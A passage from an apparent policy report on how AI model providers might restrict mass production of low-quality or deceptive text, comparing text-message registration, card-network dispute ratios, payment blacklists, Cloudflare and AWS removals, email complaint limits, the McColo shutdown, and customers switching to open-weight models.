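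The evidence on whether registration reduces spam is poor. According to the FTC, Americans reported losing $470 million in 2024 to scams that began with a text, more than five times as much as in 2020, although the number of reports had fallen. Registration did not end text fraud, but these figures can't show whether it reduced unwanted texts from registered businesses or how large the losses would have been without it. Many scammers use banks of ordinary SIM cards or internet services such as iMessage, which the scheme does not cover. No independent study appears to have separated the effect of registration from other changes in those years.

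Even if registration works for text messages, it may work less well for AI models. Every message to a Verizon customer has to pass through Verizon's network, so a sender cannot avoid Verizon's rules by switching suppliers. But a publisher that OpenAI refuses can go to another provider or download a model.

### Who would bear the cost

Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial crime rules in 2022, though that figure covers much more than identity checks. They expected their own scheme to be cheap because it would apply to only a few very large customers. A provider looking for mass producers would have to check far more customers, since a spammer like AkiraBot can be smaller than an ordinary software business.

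Even a low error rate could do a lot of damage. If a provider checked all one million accounts in the earlier example and wrongly refused 1% of the honest ones, it would turn away 9,950 legitimate customers, about twice the number of mass producers it was trying to find. Large companies have staff to sort out a wrongful refusal, but a two-person firm may lose the contract it needed the model for.

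In *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, on OpenAI's developer forum, developers describe getting stuck after a failed verification and waiting days for support. *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, on the same forum, says that a third party confirmed the document was genuine, but that OpenAI still refused access, gave no reason and allowed no second attempt. People rarely post about checks that go smoothly, so the forum can't show how often they fail. But OpenAI itself says that staff cannot override a result and that it will not give further details of a decision, which leaves a refused customer with little to appeal against.

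Some people cannot supply the right document. OpenAI accepts identity documents only from countries it supports, and it refuses photocopies, scans and digital identity cards. Banks may accept a photocopy when they verify a company's owners, and FinCEN also lets them use other methods, such as checking references with another financial institution. The phone companies have a simpler registration for sole traders without a business tax number, who confirm a code on their phone and get a lower daily limit. A model provider could give freelancers a similar option in countries where few people have passports.

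Identity checks need not end anonymous publishing. A romance novelist can give a provider her legal name and still publish under 21 others. The danger is that someone else could obtain the provider's records. The Venezuelan news organisations that used AI presenters to protect their journalists would have had to trust a foreign company with a name that their government might want. Hackers could also steal the records. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that a breach at an outside contractor might have exposed images of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

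A provider could start by asking customers what their bulk output is for, since purpose reveals more about mass production than a name does. It could keep the question short, because the answer can be as sensitive as a passport when it describes an unannounced product or a newspaper's unpublished investigation. The provider could then ask for documents only when the answer is implausible or the account appears to be one of several, so most customers would never have to show identification.

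If providers shared the names of customers they had banned, as payment companies do with merchants, a ban would be much harder to escape. A mistaken ban would also do more harm, because it would shut the customer out of every provider that shared the list.

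## What the record of payment processors shows

Card companies share a list of merchants that banks have dropped. They also fine or drop merchants whose customers complain too often, which doesn't require judging the merchants' goods. Supporters of policing can cite this as proof that private companies can control abuse on a large scale, while opponents can point to the lawful businesses that lost the ability to take payments.

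### Who can refuse a payment

When someone buys a $10 book online, the shop sends the card number and price to its own bank, the acquiring bank. That bank forwards the request through a card network, such as Visa or Mastercard, to the issuing bank, which gave the buyer the card. If the issuing bank approves, the shop hears within seconds and gets the money later. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) counts at least five parties to every such payment, including the buyer and the shop. Many shops also use a payment processor, such as Stripe or PayPal, to deal with the banks.

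Every company between the buyer and the shop can stop a lawful sale. The issuing bank can decline a whole category of purchases. The network can write rules for all its banks and fine those that break them. A processor has to satisfy both the network and the acquiring bank, so it may refuse anything that either might object to.

The acquiring bank has the most money at risk. When a buyer successfully disputes a charge, the bank must return the money (a chargeback), and it bears the loss if the shop has disappeared by then. Many banks therefore refuse to serve entire industries, including legal ones such as pornography and multi-level marketing.

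Other banks accept these merchants but charge them more. According to McCoy and colleagues, an ordinary shop might pay under 2% of each sale, while a high-risk one might pay 10% or more. The bank may also hold back another 10% of revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover later disputes. For a merchant selling $100,000 a month, the bank would be holding $30,000 to $60,000 at any time. These terms work a little like the $5 charge on travel guides, since a risky merchant can stay in business if its sales are worth the extra cost.

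### Counting complaints

Visa measures online merchants with a simple ratio:

ratio = (fraud reports + disputes) / settled transactions

Visa (2025) limited a merchant's fraud reports and disputes to 2.2% of transactions in most regions and lowered the limit to 1.5% from 1 April 2026. It applies only to merchants with at least 1,500 fraud reports and disputes in a month. In Central and Eastern Europe, the Middle East and Africa, the limit is still 2.2%, with a lower minimum count.

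Visa normally charges no fee for a first breach within 12 months, according to the payment company Checkout.com's *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*. After that, it charges $8 for each dispute or fraud report. A shop with 100,000 online sales and 1,600 disputes and fraud reports in a month has a ratio of 1.6%, which was acceptable in March 2026 but excessive in April. A repeat breach would cost $12,800. One purchase with a stolen card can count twice if the issuing bank reports the fraud and the cardholder also disputes the charge.

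Visa also sets limits for the acquiring bank, based on all its merchants together. It classes a bank as "above standard" when complaints reach 0.5% of transactions and "excessive" at 0.7%. Suppose a small shop has 10,000 sales and 1,000 complaints. Its ratio is 10%, but it is below the minimum count for merchants. If its bank handles a million transactions, the shop accounts for 1% of the sales but a fifth of the 5,000 complaints that would put the bank above standard, so the bank has good reason to drop it.

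The bank may also drop a merchant that is well within its own limit because of complaints about the bank's other merchants. Once the bank's overall ratio reaches 0.7%, Visa charges it for complaints about any merchant at 0.5% or more, which can make that merchant expensive to keep.

Dividing complaints by sales protects large honest businesses. A retailer that sells ten times as much can receive ten times as many complaints without raising its ratio. A cap on how much text a customer generates has no such adjustment.

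### Mastercard's list of dropped merchants

Mastercard runs the shared list, MATCH Pro. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), an acquiring bank must check the list before it signs up a merchant. If the bank later ends the relationship and has reason to believe one of the listed grounds applies, it must add the merchant within five days.

One ground is excessive chargebacks, meaning more than 1.5% of sales and at least $5,000 in total over three months. Other grounds include fraud, illegal sales, insolvency and failure to meet data security standards. None concerns the quality of what the merchant sells.

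An entry can include up to five of the merchant's owners, which makes it harder for them to return under a new company name. The system also looks for similar spellings, such as "Lee" and "Li". A bank may still accept a listed merchant, but must decide whether the risk is worth taking.

Entries on Mastercard's list last five years. Mastercard's rules allow early removal only if the bank says it made a mistake or if a merchant listed for poor data security has fixed the problem. A merchant that has reduced its chargebacks has to wait the full five years. It can ask the bank to remove the entry, and the bank must reply within 30 days, but the decision is largely up to the bank that dropped the merchant. Mastercard also warns that a listed person may be someone whose identity was stolen to open an account.

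A shared list of banned AI customers could have the same faults. The grounds for a ban would also be harder to apply consistently, because providers might disagree about whether a customer had produced "slop", whereas banks can verify a chargeback rate.

### Following the spammers' money

The best evidence that refusing to process payments can work comes from studies of email spam. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam. They concentrated on sites selling medicines, replica luxury goods and software, and found behind them 45 sales programmes that ran the shops, took the payments and paid spammers a commission for bringing in buyers.

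The researchers then tried to buy from the sites. Banks approved 76 of the 120 attempts, and the card records showed that the sellers used only 13 banks. Three banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by how much spam advertised each programme, and one of them, in Azerbaijan, handled over 60%. These percentages assume that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, which the test purchases supported with two exceptions.

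Levchenko and colleagues argued that banks were the spammers' weak point because they were hard to replace. A new web address could cost less than $1, and servers were cheap and plentiful, but a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and few banks wanted spammers as customers.

McCoy and colleagues tested this idea when brand owners and card networks began closing sellers' accounts. They followed 40 programmes for about two years and made 429 successful purchases through 30 banks. Brand owners made their own purchases, identified the sellers' accounts and complained to the networks, which put pressure on the banks. Nearly every account named in a complaint disappeared within 30 days.

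The sellers often reappeared elsewhere. The researchers recorded what happened the next time they tried to buy from a programme after one of its accounts had gone out of use:

| Next attempt to buy | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Succeeded through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

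Complaints mostly led sellers to switch banks. Sales stopped only slightly more often after a complaint than when an account closed without one. Among software sellers, sales stopped in 6 of the 16 cases with a complaint and 8 of the 44 without. Complaints made no visible difference among pharmacies, where sales stopped in 4 of 32 cases with a complaint and 26 of 141 without. These numbers are small, and some sellers may have refused an order because they suspected an undercover buyer.

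McCoy and colleagues thought the damage was greater than the table alone would suggest. A seller that lost its bank could also lose the money the bank was holding back, often more than $1 million. In late 2011, after a large software company complained about every seller and then about each new account, one participant on a Russian-language forum wrote that all the counterfeit software programmes had closed. The pharmacy campaign was less thorough and faced a larger, more profitable trade.

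Sellers that stayed in business found ways round the complaints. Two software programmes kept their banks by removing the complaining company's products while still selling counterfeits of other brands. Some pharmacies replaced Viagra with a generic version, hoping to avoid trademark complaints. Others disguised their sales. At the start of the study, nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but in its last two months almost 70% carried an incorrect one, such as cosmetics or groceries. One software seller took payments through a car rental agency in Spain.

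Precautions against undercover buyers also cost sellers money. After one pharmacy programme began asking new customers for photo identification, one of its marketers reported that only about 10% of orders were going through.

Much of this trade was illegal or infringed someone's rights. A software company could prove its case by buying one counterfeit copy. Even so, Levchenko and colleagues noted that the sales might be legal where the banks were, and that herbal products were largely unregulated. The studies show that companies can badly damage a business by refusing to process its payments, at least when they agree on what is forbidden and keep pursuing violations. Anyone campaigning against a publisher of honestly labelled travel guides would have no comparable violation to prove.

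### Operation Choke Point

Government pressure on banks can affect lawful businesses too. In 2013 the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks and payment processors that served fraudulent merchants. The department subpoenaed more than 50 banks and processors. Its first case was against Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina. The bank allegedly let a processor withdraw money from people's accounts for fraudulent merchants, including payday lenders, despite very high rates of returned payments. It settled for $1.2 million in January 2014.

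The department's defenders said it was pursuing fraud. A high rate of returned payments is a warning sign, much like a high dispute rate, and a bank that sees it and keeps collecting fees is helping the merchant take people's money.

Critics said the investigation frightened banks into dropping whole industries. They pointed to a 2011 list of merchant types associated with high risk from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, which included sellers of firearms, tobacco and pornography alongside Ponzi schemes. In a 2014 report, Republican staff on the House oversight committee accused the Justice Department of using the threat of investigation to cut off lawful lenders. A bank that earned little from a payday lender could avoid a subpoena by closing the account, even if the lender had done nothing wrong.

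Later reviews gave each side some support. In 2015 the Justice Department's internal ethics office found no evidence that its lawyers had set out to target lawful businesses. The FDIC's inspector general found that the agency had played only a minor part in the operation, but that some of its staff had been hostile to payday lending. The FDIC withdrew its list in 2014, and in 2017 the Justice Department, under a new administration, said the operation was over and called it misguided.

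Model providers could react as the banks did. If a government warned them that they could face investigation for serving lenders, they might refuse every lender, including one that wanted help writing a clear explanation of its fees.

### The games removed from Steam and itch.io

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian group that campaigns against the sexual exploitation of women and girls, published an open letter to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment companies. The group asked them to stop processing payments for game shops that sold games depicting rape, incest and child sexual abuse.

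Within days Valve, which runs the game shop Steam, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks. It removed a number of adult games, many of them about incest. On 24 July itch.io, a smaller shop for independent games, hid all its adult material from search and browsing, including free games. It said it had to act quickly to protect its ability to take payments. It restored the free material about a week later and began looking for processors that would accept the rest.

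Campaigners argued that payment companies should not profit from games that present sexual violence as entertainment. Developers replied that the shops had also hidden lawful work, including serious games about sexuality and abuse, without warning them. Laws on such material vary, and some of the games may have been illegal in some countries, but itch.io hid everything in the category before checking individual titles.

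The companies disagreed about who had made the decision. Mastercard said on 1 August that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve said that Mastercard had declined to speak to it directly. It also said that its payment processors had rejected its policy of selling legal games, citing a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage the brand. Both accounts could be accurate, because banks and processors afraid of breaking the rule could have objected to games that Mastercard had never evaluated.

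The same thing could happen with AI. If a provider wrote a vague rule against "low-quality content", a company reselling its model might drop every romance writer to be safe. The provider could then truthfully say that it had never objected to romance novels.

A broad rule can also have lasting effects. Mastercard's list has a category for merchants that engage in practices its rulebook prohibits, and the brand rule is in the same chapter as those prohibitions. A small shop dropped by its bank for selling offensive but lawful games could presumably end up on the list for five years.

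### The fair-banking order

On 7 August 2025, President Trump signed "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans", an executive order. It opposes "politicized or unlawful debanking", which includes refusing people services because of their political or religious beliefs or their "lawful business activities", as quoted in DLA Piper's *“Fair banking” Executive Order targets politicized debanking and reputational risk* (2025). The order told bank regulators to stop considering "reputation risk", the danger that a customer will make a bank look bad.

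Nelson and Moran's *Executive Order Briefing* (2025) reports that agencies also had to review past practices, get affected customers reinstated and produce a wider strategy within 180 days. Covington's *Executive Order Raises Temperature on Debanking Issues* (2025) reports that the executive order covers more kinds of financial institution than a "fair access" rule from the end of Trump's first term, which the Biden administration put on hold.

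Regulators have since put much of this into practice. In September 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, warned that debanking could count against a bank that wanted to open branches or merge, and could lower its rating for serving its community, according to Woods Rogers' *“Fair Banking” Executive Order Directs Federal Regulators to Address Debanking* (2025). On 7 April 2026 the OCC and the FDIC issued a final rule that forbids both agencies to criticise or penalise a bank over reputation risk, according to the OCC's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026).

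The rule took effect on 9 June. It also bars the OCC and FDIC from punishing a bank to discourage lawful business that officials dislike "for political reasons" (FDIC, 2026). The Federal Reserve had removed reputation risk from its examinations in June 2025 and proposed a similar rule in February 2026, but had not finalized it when the other two agencies finalized theirs (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule*, 2026).

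Supporters see these changes as a fix for Choke Point, because a regulator can no longer use vague concerns about reputation to make a bank drop a lawful customer. Opponents can object that a bank may have sound reasons to avoid a controversial business, and that the threat to its merger plans is government pressure to keep such customers. A cautious bank might keep a customer with a high dispute rate because it fears being accused of political bias.

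The April rule would probably not have saved the games, because it restricts regulators, while the pressure on Steam came from campaigners through private companies. A bank can also still refuse a merchant because of fraud or chargebacks. The rule does not apply to model providers, but a legislature that wanted to protect lawful AI customers could similarly forbid officials to press providers into dropping them.

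### Complaints that never reach the provider

A disputed charge is an objection from the person who paid, though it can be dishonest or mistaken. When a publisher uses a model to produce 500 poor travel guides, the model provider's paying customer is the publisher, which got what it ordered and has no complaint. The readers who wasted an afternoon on the guides have no account with the provider.

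The provider knows how much a customer produces, which is roughly comparable to the denominator of Visa's ratio, but it has no equivalent for the numerator.

A bookshop could supply some of the missing information. Suppose it told the provider that 400 of the 10,000 people who bought a publisher's guides had asked for refunds. The provider could compare that 4% with a published limit and send a warning without reading the guides. The two companies would need a way to match the books to the publisher's account, and the bookshop would have to share sales data it normally keeps private.

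Refunds would still miss much of the harm. Few people would bother to claim back $3 for a dull guide, listeners to a free podcast have nothing to claim, and people who scroll past bad books never buy them. A lawful seller of adult games, however, might face disputes from buyers who enjoyed the game but didn't want a partner to see the charge.

Complaints from buyers would be more useful where an AI provider's customer deceives people who pay. The Chinese studio that advertised AI personas as real people gave Anthropic few clues in its instructions to Claude. If its apps charged users by card, anyone who discovered that the personas were AI could dispute the payment, and the studio's bank might have evidence of the deception before Anthropic did.

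## What the record of cloud hosts and email services shows

People can report an unwanted email with one click, and email services count these reports and suspend businesses that attract too many. Companies that host or protect websites have no such count. In a few well-known cases they have dropped a customer over what it published or let others publish, and each decision drew criticism.

### Cloudflare's three removals

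Cloudflare protects websites from attackers who try to crash them with floods of traffic. It doesn't host most of the sites it protects, but a site with determined enemies may not stay online for long without such a service.

In August 2017 Cloudflare dropped the Daily Stormer, a neo-Nazi site. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, wrote in *Why We Terminated Daily Stormer* that the tipping point was a claim by the site's staff that Cloudflare secretly shared their ideology. Most of the post explains why the decision was dangerous. Few companies have networks large enough to absorb big cyberattacks, so without agreed rules those few would largely decide what could be online. Hackers had already asked Cloudflare to get out of the way so they could attack the site.

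Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, called his 2017 decision to drop the neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer "arbitrary" in an internal email, according to Fortune (2017). The Electronic Frontier Foundation warned that any tactic companies used against neo-Nazis would soon be used against others.

Two years later Cloudflare dropped 8chan, a barely moderated forum. The suspected gunman in a mass shooting in El Paso had apparently posted a screed there just before the attack, and 8chan was linked to two other shootings that year. In *Terminating Service for 8Chan*, Prince called the forum "lawless by design" but expected it to return. The Daily Stormer had soon come back online through a Cloudflare competitor that advertised that it ignored legal process. The site later bragged that it had more readers than ever.

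*Cloudflare's abuse policies & approach*, a general policy by Prince and Starzak published on 31 August 2022, set different rules for different services. Cloudflare may remove illegal or harmful content that it stores itself. It would withdraw protection against attacks only on legal grounds, much as a telephone company doesn't cut off a customer for saying racist things and a fire department doesn't ask about a householder's morals. For the most basic services, such as the directories that turn a site's name into an address, it would generally fight even court orders, because restrictions on those services apply worldwide.

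Prince and Starzak also reported that after each of the two earlier removals, authoritarian governments tried much more often to get Cloudflare to drop human rights organisations, often quoting the company's own justification. They gave no figures, and the account suits Cloudflare, which would rather not make these decisions. Still, it is a specific example of the outside demands civil liberties groups had warned about.

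Three days after publishing the policy, Cloudflare blocked Kiwi Farms, a forum known for targeting women and minorities. Cloudflare's *Blocking Kiwifarms* (2022) said that threats on the site had escalated within 48 hours into an immediate danger to life, and that the police were moving too slowly. It said the policy still stood, and even that waiting for legal process would have been appropriate with the Daily Stormer and 8chan.

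Some critics thought Cloudflare should have taken more responsibility. Platformer's *How Cloudflare got Kiwi Farms wrong* admired the company for thinking its policies through but disagreed with how it applied them. Techdirt's *An (Im)perfect Way Forward On Infrastructure Moderation?* rejected the comparison of Cloudflare to a fire department, since societies need fire departments and the internet could function without Cloudflare. But it also thought such companies should not make decisions about content, and called Cloudflare's position impossible.

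### Amazon and Parler

Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump, ran on servers rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). AWS suspended it on 11 January 2021, five days after the attack on the US Capitol. In a court filing, AWS said it had warned Parler repeatedly since November about posts that planned or encouraged violence, and that Parler was unwilling and unable to remove them. *Court Rejects Parler's Demand That Amazon Host Its Services*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reports that Parler, which claimed 15 million accounts, did not deny that users had broken AWS's rules but said it was working on the problem.

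Parler sued, alleging that AWS had broken its contract and colluded with Twitter. The suit made no free-speech claim, according to WORLD's *Judge sides with Amazon in dispute over Parler deplatforming*. On 21 January a judge refused to order AWS to restore the service while the case continued. She called the evidence of collusion "dwindlingly slight" and pointed to a clause that let AWS end the service immediately if Parler failed to moderate offensive content. *Parler loses early legal battle to get its Trump-friendly social network back* (Rosenblatt, 2021) reported that by then Parler had only a bare-bones web presence, through a Russian-owned service.

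AWS dropped a lawful business for failing to control its users. Some of their posts may have been illegal threats, so AWS was not objecting only to lawful speech.

Other infrastructure companies were uneasy about this. Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payment company Stripe, kept Parler as a customer because nobody could know right away how responsible it was for the violence. He also disliked that many companies had acted at once under intense pressure. Prince wondered whether Parler was lawless or had just fallen behind on moderation.

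### How far a company is from the audience

Ben Thompson responded to the 8chan decision in his newsletter, Stratechery, with a general theory of who should moderate. *A Framework for Moderation* arranges internet companies in a "stack", with services where people publish directly, such as Facebook and YouTube, at the top, internet service providers at the bottom, and companies such as Cloudflare and AWS in between. Thompson argues that the further down the stack a company is, the more it should limit itself to judging whether content is legal.

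Thompson reasons that Facebook and YouTube are partly responsible for how far posts spread, because they recommend posts as well as carry them. People they ban can publish elsewhere, but an infrastructure company may decide whether a site exists at all. It also doesn't answer to the site's readers, who may never have heard of it. Thompson accepts that if the services that deal directly with users refuse to moderate, an infrastructure company may have to step in, as Cloudflare did with 8chan.

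Thompson also answers the objection that a banned site will just move. He thinks making a site harder to find has value, because casual visitors may not follow it. This argument works better for forums that radicalise people than for travel guides, which readers find through a bookshop whichever model wrote them.

In a March 2021 interview about internet infrastructure, Microsoft president Brad Smith told Stratechery that people expect a service to review individual posts when it meets at least two of three tests: it controls individual pieces of content, it faces the public, and its content tends to go viral.

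A model provider that sells access to businesses meets only part of one of the three tests. It can refuse to write a particular page, but it can't take the page down once the customer has published it. Readers don't deal with the provider, and it has no feed where content could go viral. (OpenAI did meet all three tests when it ran Sora, its video app.) Smith's approach would therefore treat most of what a provider does as infrastructure, and would have the provider ask whether a customer has reasonable controls of its own.

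However, Thompson and Smith were discussing companies that carry or process other people's writing, whereas a model provider's system writes the text itself. The provider is as far from the audience as a web host but nearly as involved in writing the text as an author, and Thompson's stack doesn't include that kind of company.

An AI model provider has good reason to answer for the content of the text because its model writes it. If a customer asks for articles by 40 invented reporters, the provider's own model would produce the deceptive articles. But the provider has little contact with the audience, so it learns little about whether anyone wants the output.

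Two of Thompson's reasons for caution also apply less to a model provider. If Cloudflare drops a site, attackers can take down everything on it. If a model provider refuses the publisher of 500 guides, any guides already on sale stay on sale, and the publisher can still write more by hand. A provider can also refuse one request and answer the next.

The provider loses that precision when it sells through other companies. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, told Thompson that if one user of a customer's application breaks the rules, Google often can't shut out that user without shutting down the whole application. Google instead tells the customer to enforce the rules. After the Capitol attack, Stripe similarly suspended the Trump campaign's own accounts but let other fundraising platforms built on Stripe decide for themselves. OpenAI's new rule for resellers is much the same.

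### Limits based on what recipients report

Businesses use Amazon's Simple Email Service (SES) to send newsletters, receipts and advertisements in bulk. AWS tracks two rates for each account, and its *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs* gives limits for both. The bounce rate is the share of messages that fail permanently, usually because the address doesn't exist. The complaint rate is the share that recipients report as unwanted.

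Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages to personal Gmail accounts in 24 hours. A business that does this once keeps the label permanently. Bulk senders must prove that their mail comes from the domain it names and include a one-click unsubscribe option in advertising.

| Measure | Recommended level | First response | Stronger response |
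|---|---|---|---|
| Bounces (AWS) | Below 2% | Review at 5% | Possible pause at 10% |
| Complaints (AWS) | Below 0.1% | Review at 0.1% | Possible pause at 0.5% |
| Spam reports (Google) | Below 0.1% | Worse delivery above 0.1% | No help with delivery problems above 0.3% |

Suppose that the loan broker sends its 50,000 messages through SES, using a list it has bought, and sends nothing else. If 3,000 of the addresses no longer exist, the bounce rate is 6% and AWS puts the account under review. AWS calculates the complaint rate using only messages to email companies that pass complaints back. If 30,000 of the messages went to those companies, 30 complaints would trigger a review and 150 could lead AWS to stop the broker from sending.

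Suppose also that 20,000 of the messages go to Gmail accounts on the same day, and 16,000 of them reach the inboxes of what Google calls "engaged" recipients. If 64 of those people click "report spam", the rate is 0.4%. Google will then refuse to help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below 0.3% for seven straight days.

These limits are much stricter than the 1.5% at which Visa now acts against most online merchants, presumably because reporting an email takes far less effort than disputing a payment. Even so, AWS tells senders that each complaint may represent dozens of other recipients who didn't appreciate the message but didn't report it. On that estimate, 150 complaints would mean several thousand unhappy people.

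AWS and Google can judge email by how recipients react, so neither has to decide whether the broker writes well. An elegant loan offer will fail if enough strangers report it, and bad spelling won't stop a dentist's reminder that patients want. In its FAQ, Google similarly leaves the decision about whether a message is promotional to "Message recipients, not Google".

AWS's filters look for features typical of "unsolicited or low-quality content", and a match can prompt a member of staff to investigate. But its list of typical problems for such investigations covers phishing, unsolicited mail, breaches of its acceptable use policy and uses that SES doesn't support, and doesn't mention dull writing.

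Complaint rates can mislead in both directions. A charity may exceed the limit because its subscribers have forgotten signing up, while a notorious spammer can have a very low rate. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* explains that when Gmail has already sent most of a sender's mail to spam, few recipients see it in their inboxes, so few report it. Complaints also miss some exploitation, because the borrowers whom the broker frightens most may reply to the message instead of reporting it.

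### Why email services enforce the limits

AWS earns money from every message the broker sends, but it also has a reason to stop the broker. Many SES customers send from the same internet addresses, and Google's *Email sender guidelines* warn that one sender's behaviour affects the reputation of everyone who shares its address. If the broker's mail attracts complaints, Gmail may become more likely to mark a school's newsletter from the same address as spam. AWS's *Why is my Amazon SES sending account under review or paused?* says that the company may pause an account to protect this shared reputation.

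Google also tells email services that they are responsible for their clients' sending practices and should immediately remove spammers. AWS therefore risks losing honest customers if it keeps a spammer.

AWS usually gives a customer time to fix the problem. The customer can keep sending email during a review, but has to explain what went wrong and what it has changed. If AWS pauses the customer's sending, only email is affected, so the customer's website stays up. AWS can skip the review if the problem is severe or recurring.

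AWS is less open about other parts of the process. It won't name the people who complained to it directly or show the sender their copies of the message. It also doesn't disclose how many times a customer may write to a "spamtrap" before AWS acts. Spamtraps are addresses that email companies and anti-spam groups keep to catch bad senders. Some were created for that purpose, and others were abandoned by their users long ago. A message to one suggests that the sender bought or guessed its list, or never removed dead addresses from it. The organisations that run spamtraps don't reveal the addresses even to AWS, because spammers who knew them would avoid them.

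### The fall in spam after McColo

In 2008 internet companies stopped a large amount of spam at once by cutting off one hosting company, McColo in California. It had customers who ran fake pharmacies, distributed images of child sexual abuse and controlled botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers that send spam. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, reports that complaints to the company had achieved little. On 11 November its two internet suppliers disconnected it after seeing the results of a Washington Post investigation. Six major botnets lost contact with their controllers.

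Clayton checked the effect of the shutdown at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Spam dropped sharply, while ordinary email stayed fairly steady. Before the shutdown, filters for part of the provider's customers rejected up to 900,000 messages on some days because the recipients did not exist. Afterwards they rejected about 50,000 a day.

Spam across the networks that Google monitored fell by 70% after the shutdown, according to Google's *2008* (2009), but it grew by 156% from November to late January. If Google measured that growth from the lowest point, spam was back to about 77% of its old level. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) says that volumes began to rise two weeks after the shutdown. Spam volumes had fully recovered by the second half of March, according to Google's *Spam data and trends* (2009).

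The fall therefore lasted about four months. If spam dropped to 30% of its old level and then rose steadily back over that time, the shutdown prevented roughly six weeks' worth of spam at the old rate. Two suppliers' decisions brought a large but temporary benefit. Google also suspected that spammers were adapting, either by building sturdier botnets that each sent less or by running their botnets below capacity to avoid exposing a new host.

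The conditions were unusually favourable. Much of the world's spam depended on one company, and hardly anyone would defend the criminals who sent the spam. They also had to rebuild their networks before they could send as much again, whereas a publisher that loses access to a model has much less to rebuild.

### What a model provider could adopt

A model provider could copy AWS's procedure almost unchanged. It could publish its limits, tell customers which one they had broken, and let them keep working while they fixed the problem. It could also pause only the bulk work, so a publisher under review for its travel guides could still use the model for its accounts. Parler's critics would probably have preferred a process like this. Thompson thought AWS should have acted sooner if it found Parler unacceptable, and Smith said a host shouldn't call a customer at noon and give it two hours to leave.

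An AI model provider would find this measurement much harder to copy, because readers' complaints don't reach it. Rate-based signals can't replace those complaints, since they show only how a customer works, not how readers respond to the output.

AI providers also lack the motive that email services have to police their customers. Gmail can see which service sent a message and treat mail from that service's other customers as suspect. A bookshop usually can't tell whose model wrote a guide, so it can't penalize the provider. It could if providers put an identifying mark in all their text, but then a hospital's leaflets might suffer because a content farm used the same model. Email companies reduce this problem by also tracking each sender's own domain, but a similar mark for each AI customer would let any bookshop or website link anonymous writing to an account.

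A provider would be closer to AWS's position if it ran software agents that posted to other people's websites. A website that received too much junk from those agents could block them all, and the provider's honest customers would complain.

When a customer sends its output by email, the email service can already measure complaints better than the model provider could. The model provider can still help stop people from evading the limits. Google counts mail by domain, so a broker whose account AWS had paused might ask a model to write software that spreads its 50,000 messages over 40 new domains. The model provider would see that request before any mailbox company saw the messages, and it could refuse without judging the loan or the prose.

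## Whether restrictions reduce output or move it

A provider that refuses to write the publisher's 500 guides stops contributing to them, but the public sees fewer guides only if the publisher gives up. Spammers recovered from the loss of McColo in about four months, and most counterfeit sellers who lost a bank after a complaint found another. A publisher who loses access to a model needs only to open a new account, change a few lines of code and perhaps rewrite some prompts.

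### Where a refused customer can go

A restricted customer can most easily move to a rival provider. The customer can also buy through a gateway, where switching models may only require changing one setting. Gateways now need OpenAI's approval to resell its models, but they can offer many others.

Open-weight models are even harder to withhold. Amazon released one called Ergo on 1 December 2026. *Amazon Ergo API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed nine companies selling access to it two days later. If Amazon cut off a content farm, the farm could rent the same model from one of the other eight, at least one of which charged less than Amazon.

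The French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model on 29 October. According to *Mistral Large 4* (Cornelißen, 2026), anyone may use it free of charge unless they sell model hosting, so a publisher writing its own articles needs no permission. Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, which take up roughly 500 gigabytes even when compressed. A small publisher would therefore probably rent it from a hosting company, which could in principle refuse bulk work. But a publisher could also run Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, Ministral 3, at home on a good gaming graphics card, without any provider.

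These models are good enough to mass-produce low-quality text. Amazon (2026) compared Ergo with its rivals on a range of benchmarks. On a set of very long tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 60.1, Ergo 20.5 and Mistral Large 4 7.5. On GDPval-AA, which tests professional work such as writing reports, the scores were 90.8, 86.2 and 86.7, in the same order. The best models are far ahead on work that takes hours of planning, which a bland article about restaurants doesn't need.

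Providers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose an article needs 1,000 tokens of instructions and is 1,000 tokens long, or 750 words. A thousand articles then cost the price of a million input tokens plus the price of a million output tokens. The table uses prices from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock* for Claude Sonnet 5, *Mistral Large 4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) for the Mistral models and AI Model Matrix's *Nova Micro 1.0* for Amazon's small model.

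| Model | Input / output price per million tokens | 1,000 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $3 / $15 | $18.00 |
| Ergo, bought from Amazon | $1 / $3 | $4.00 |
| Mistral Large 4 (October preview) | $0.68 / $2.09 | $2.77 |
| Mistral Small 4 | $0.15 / $0.60 | $0.75 |
| Ministral 3 14B | $0.20 / $0.20 | $0.40 |
| Nova Micro | $0.035 / $0.14 | $0.18 |

The most expensive model here costs about a hundred times as much as the cheapest. Providers also charge for the reasoning some models do before they answer, which can multiply the cost several times, though Mistral offers a low reasoning setting for simple tasks.

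### Which models content farms use

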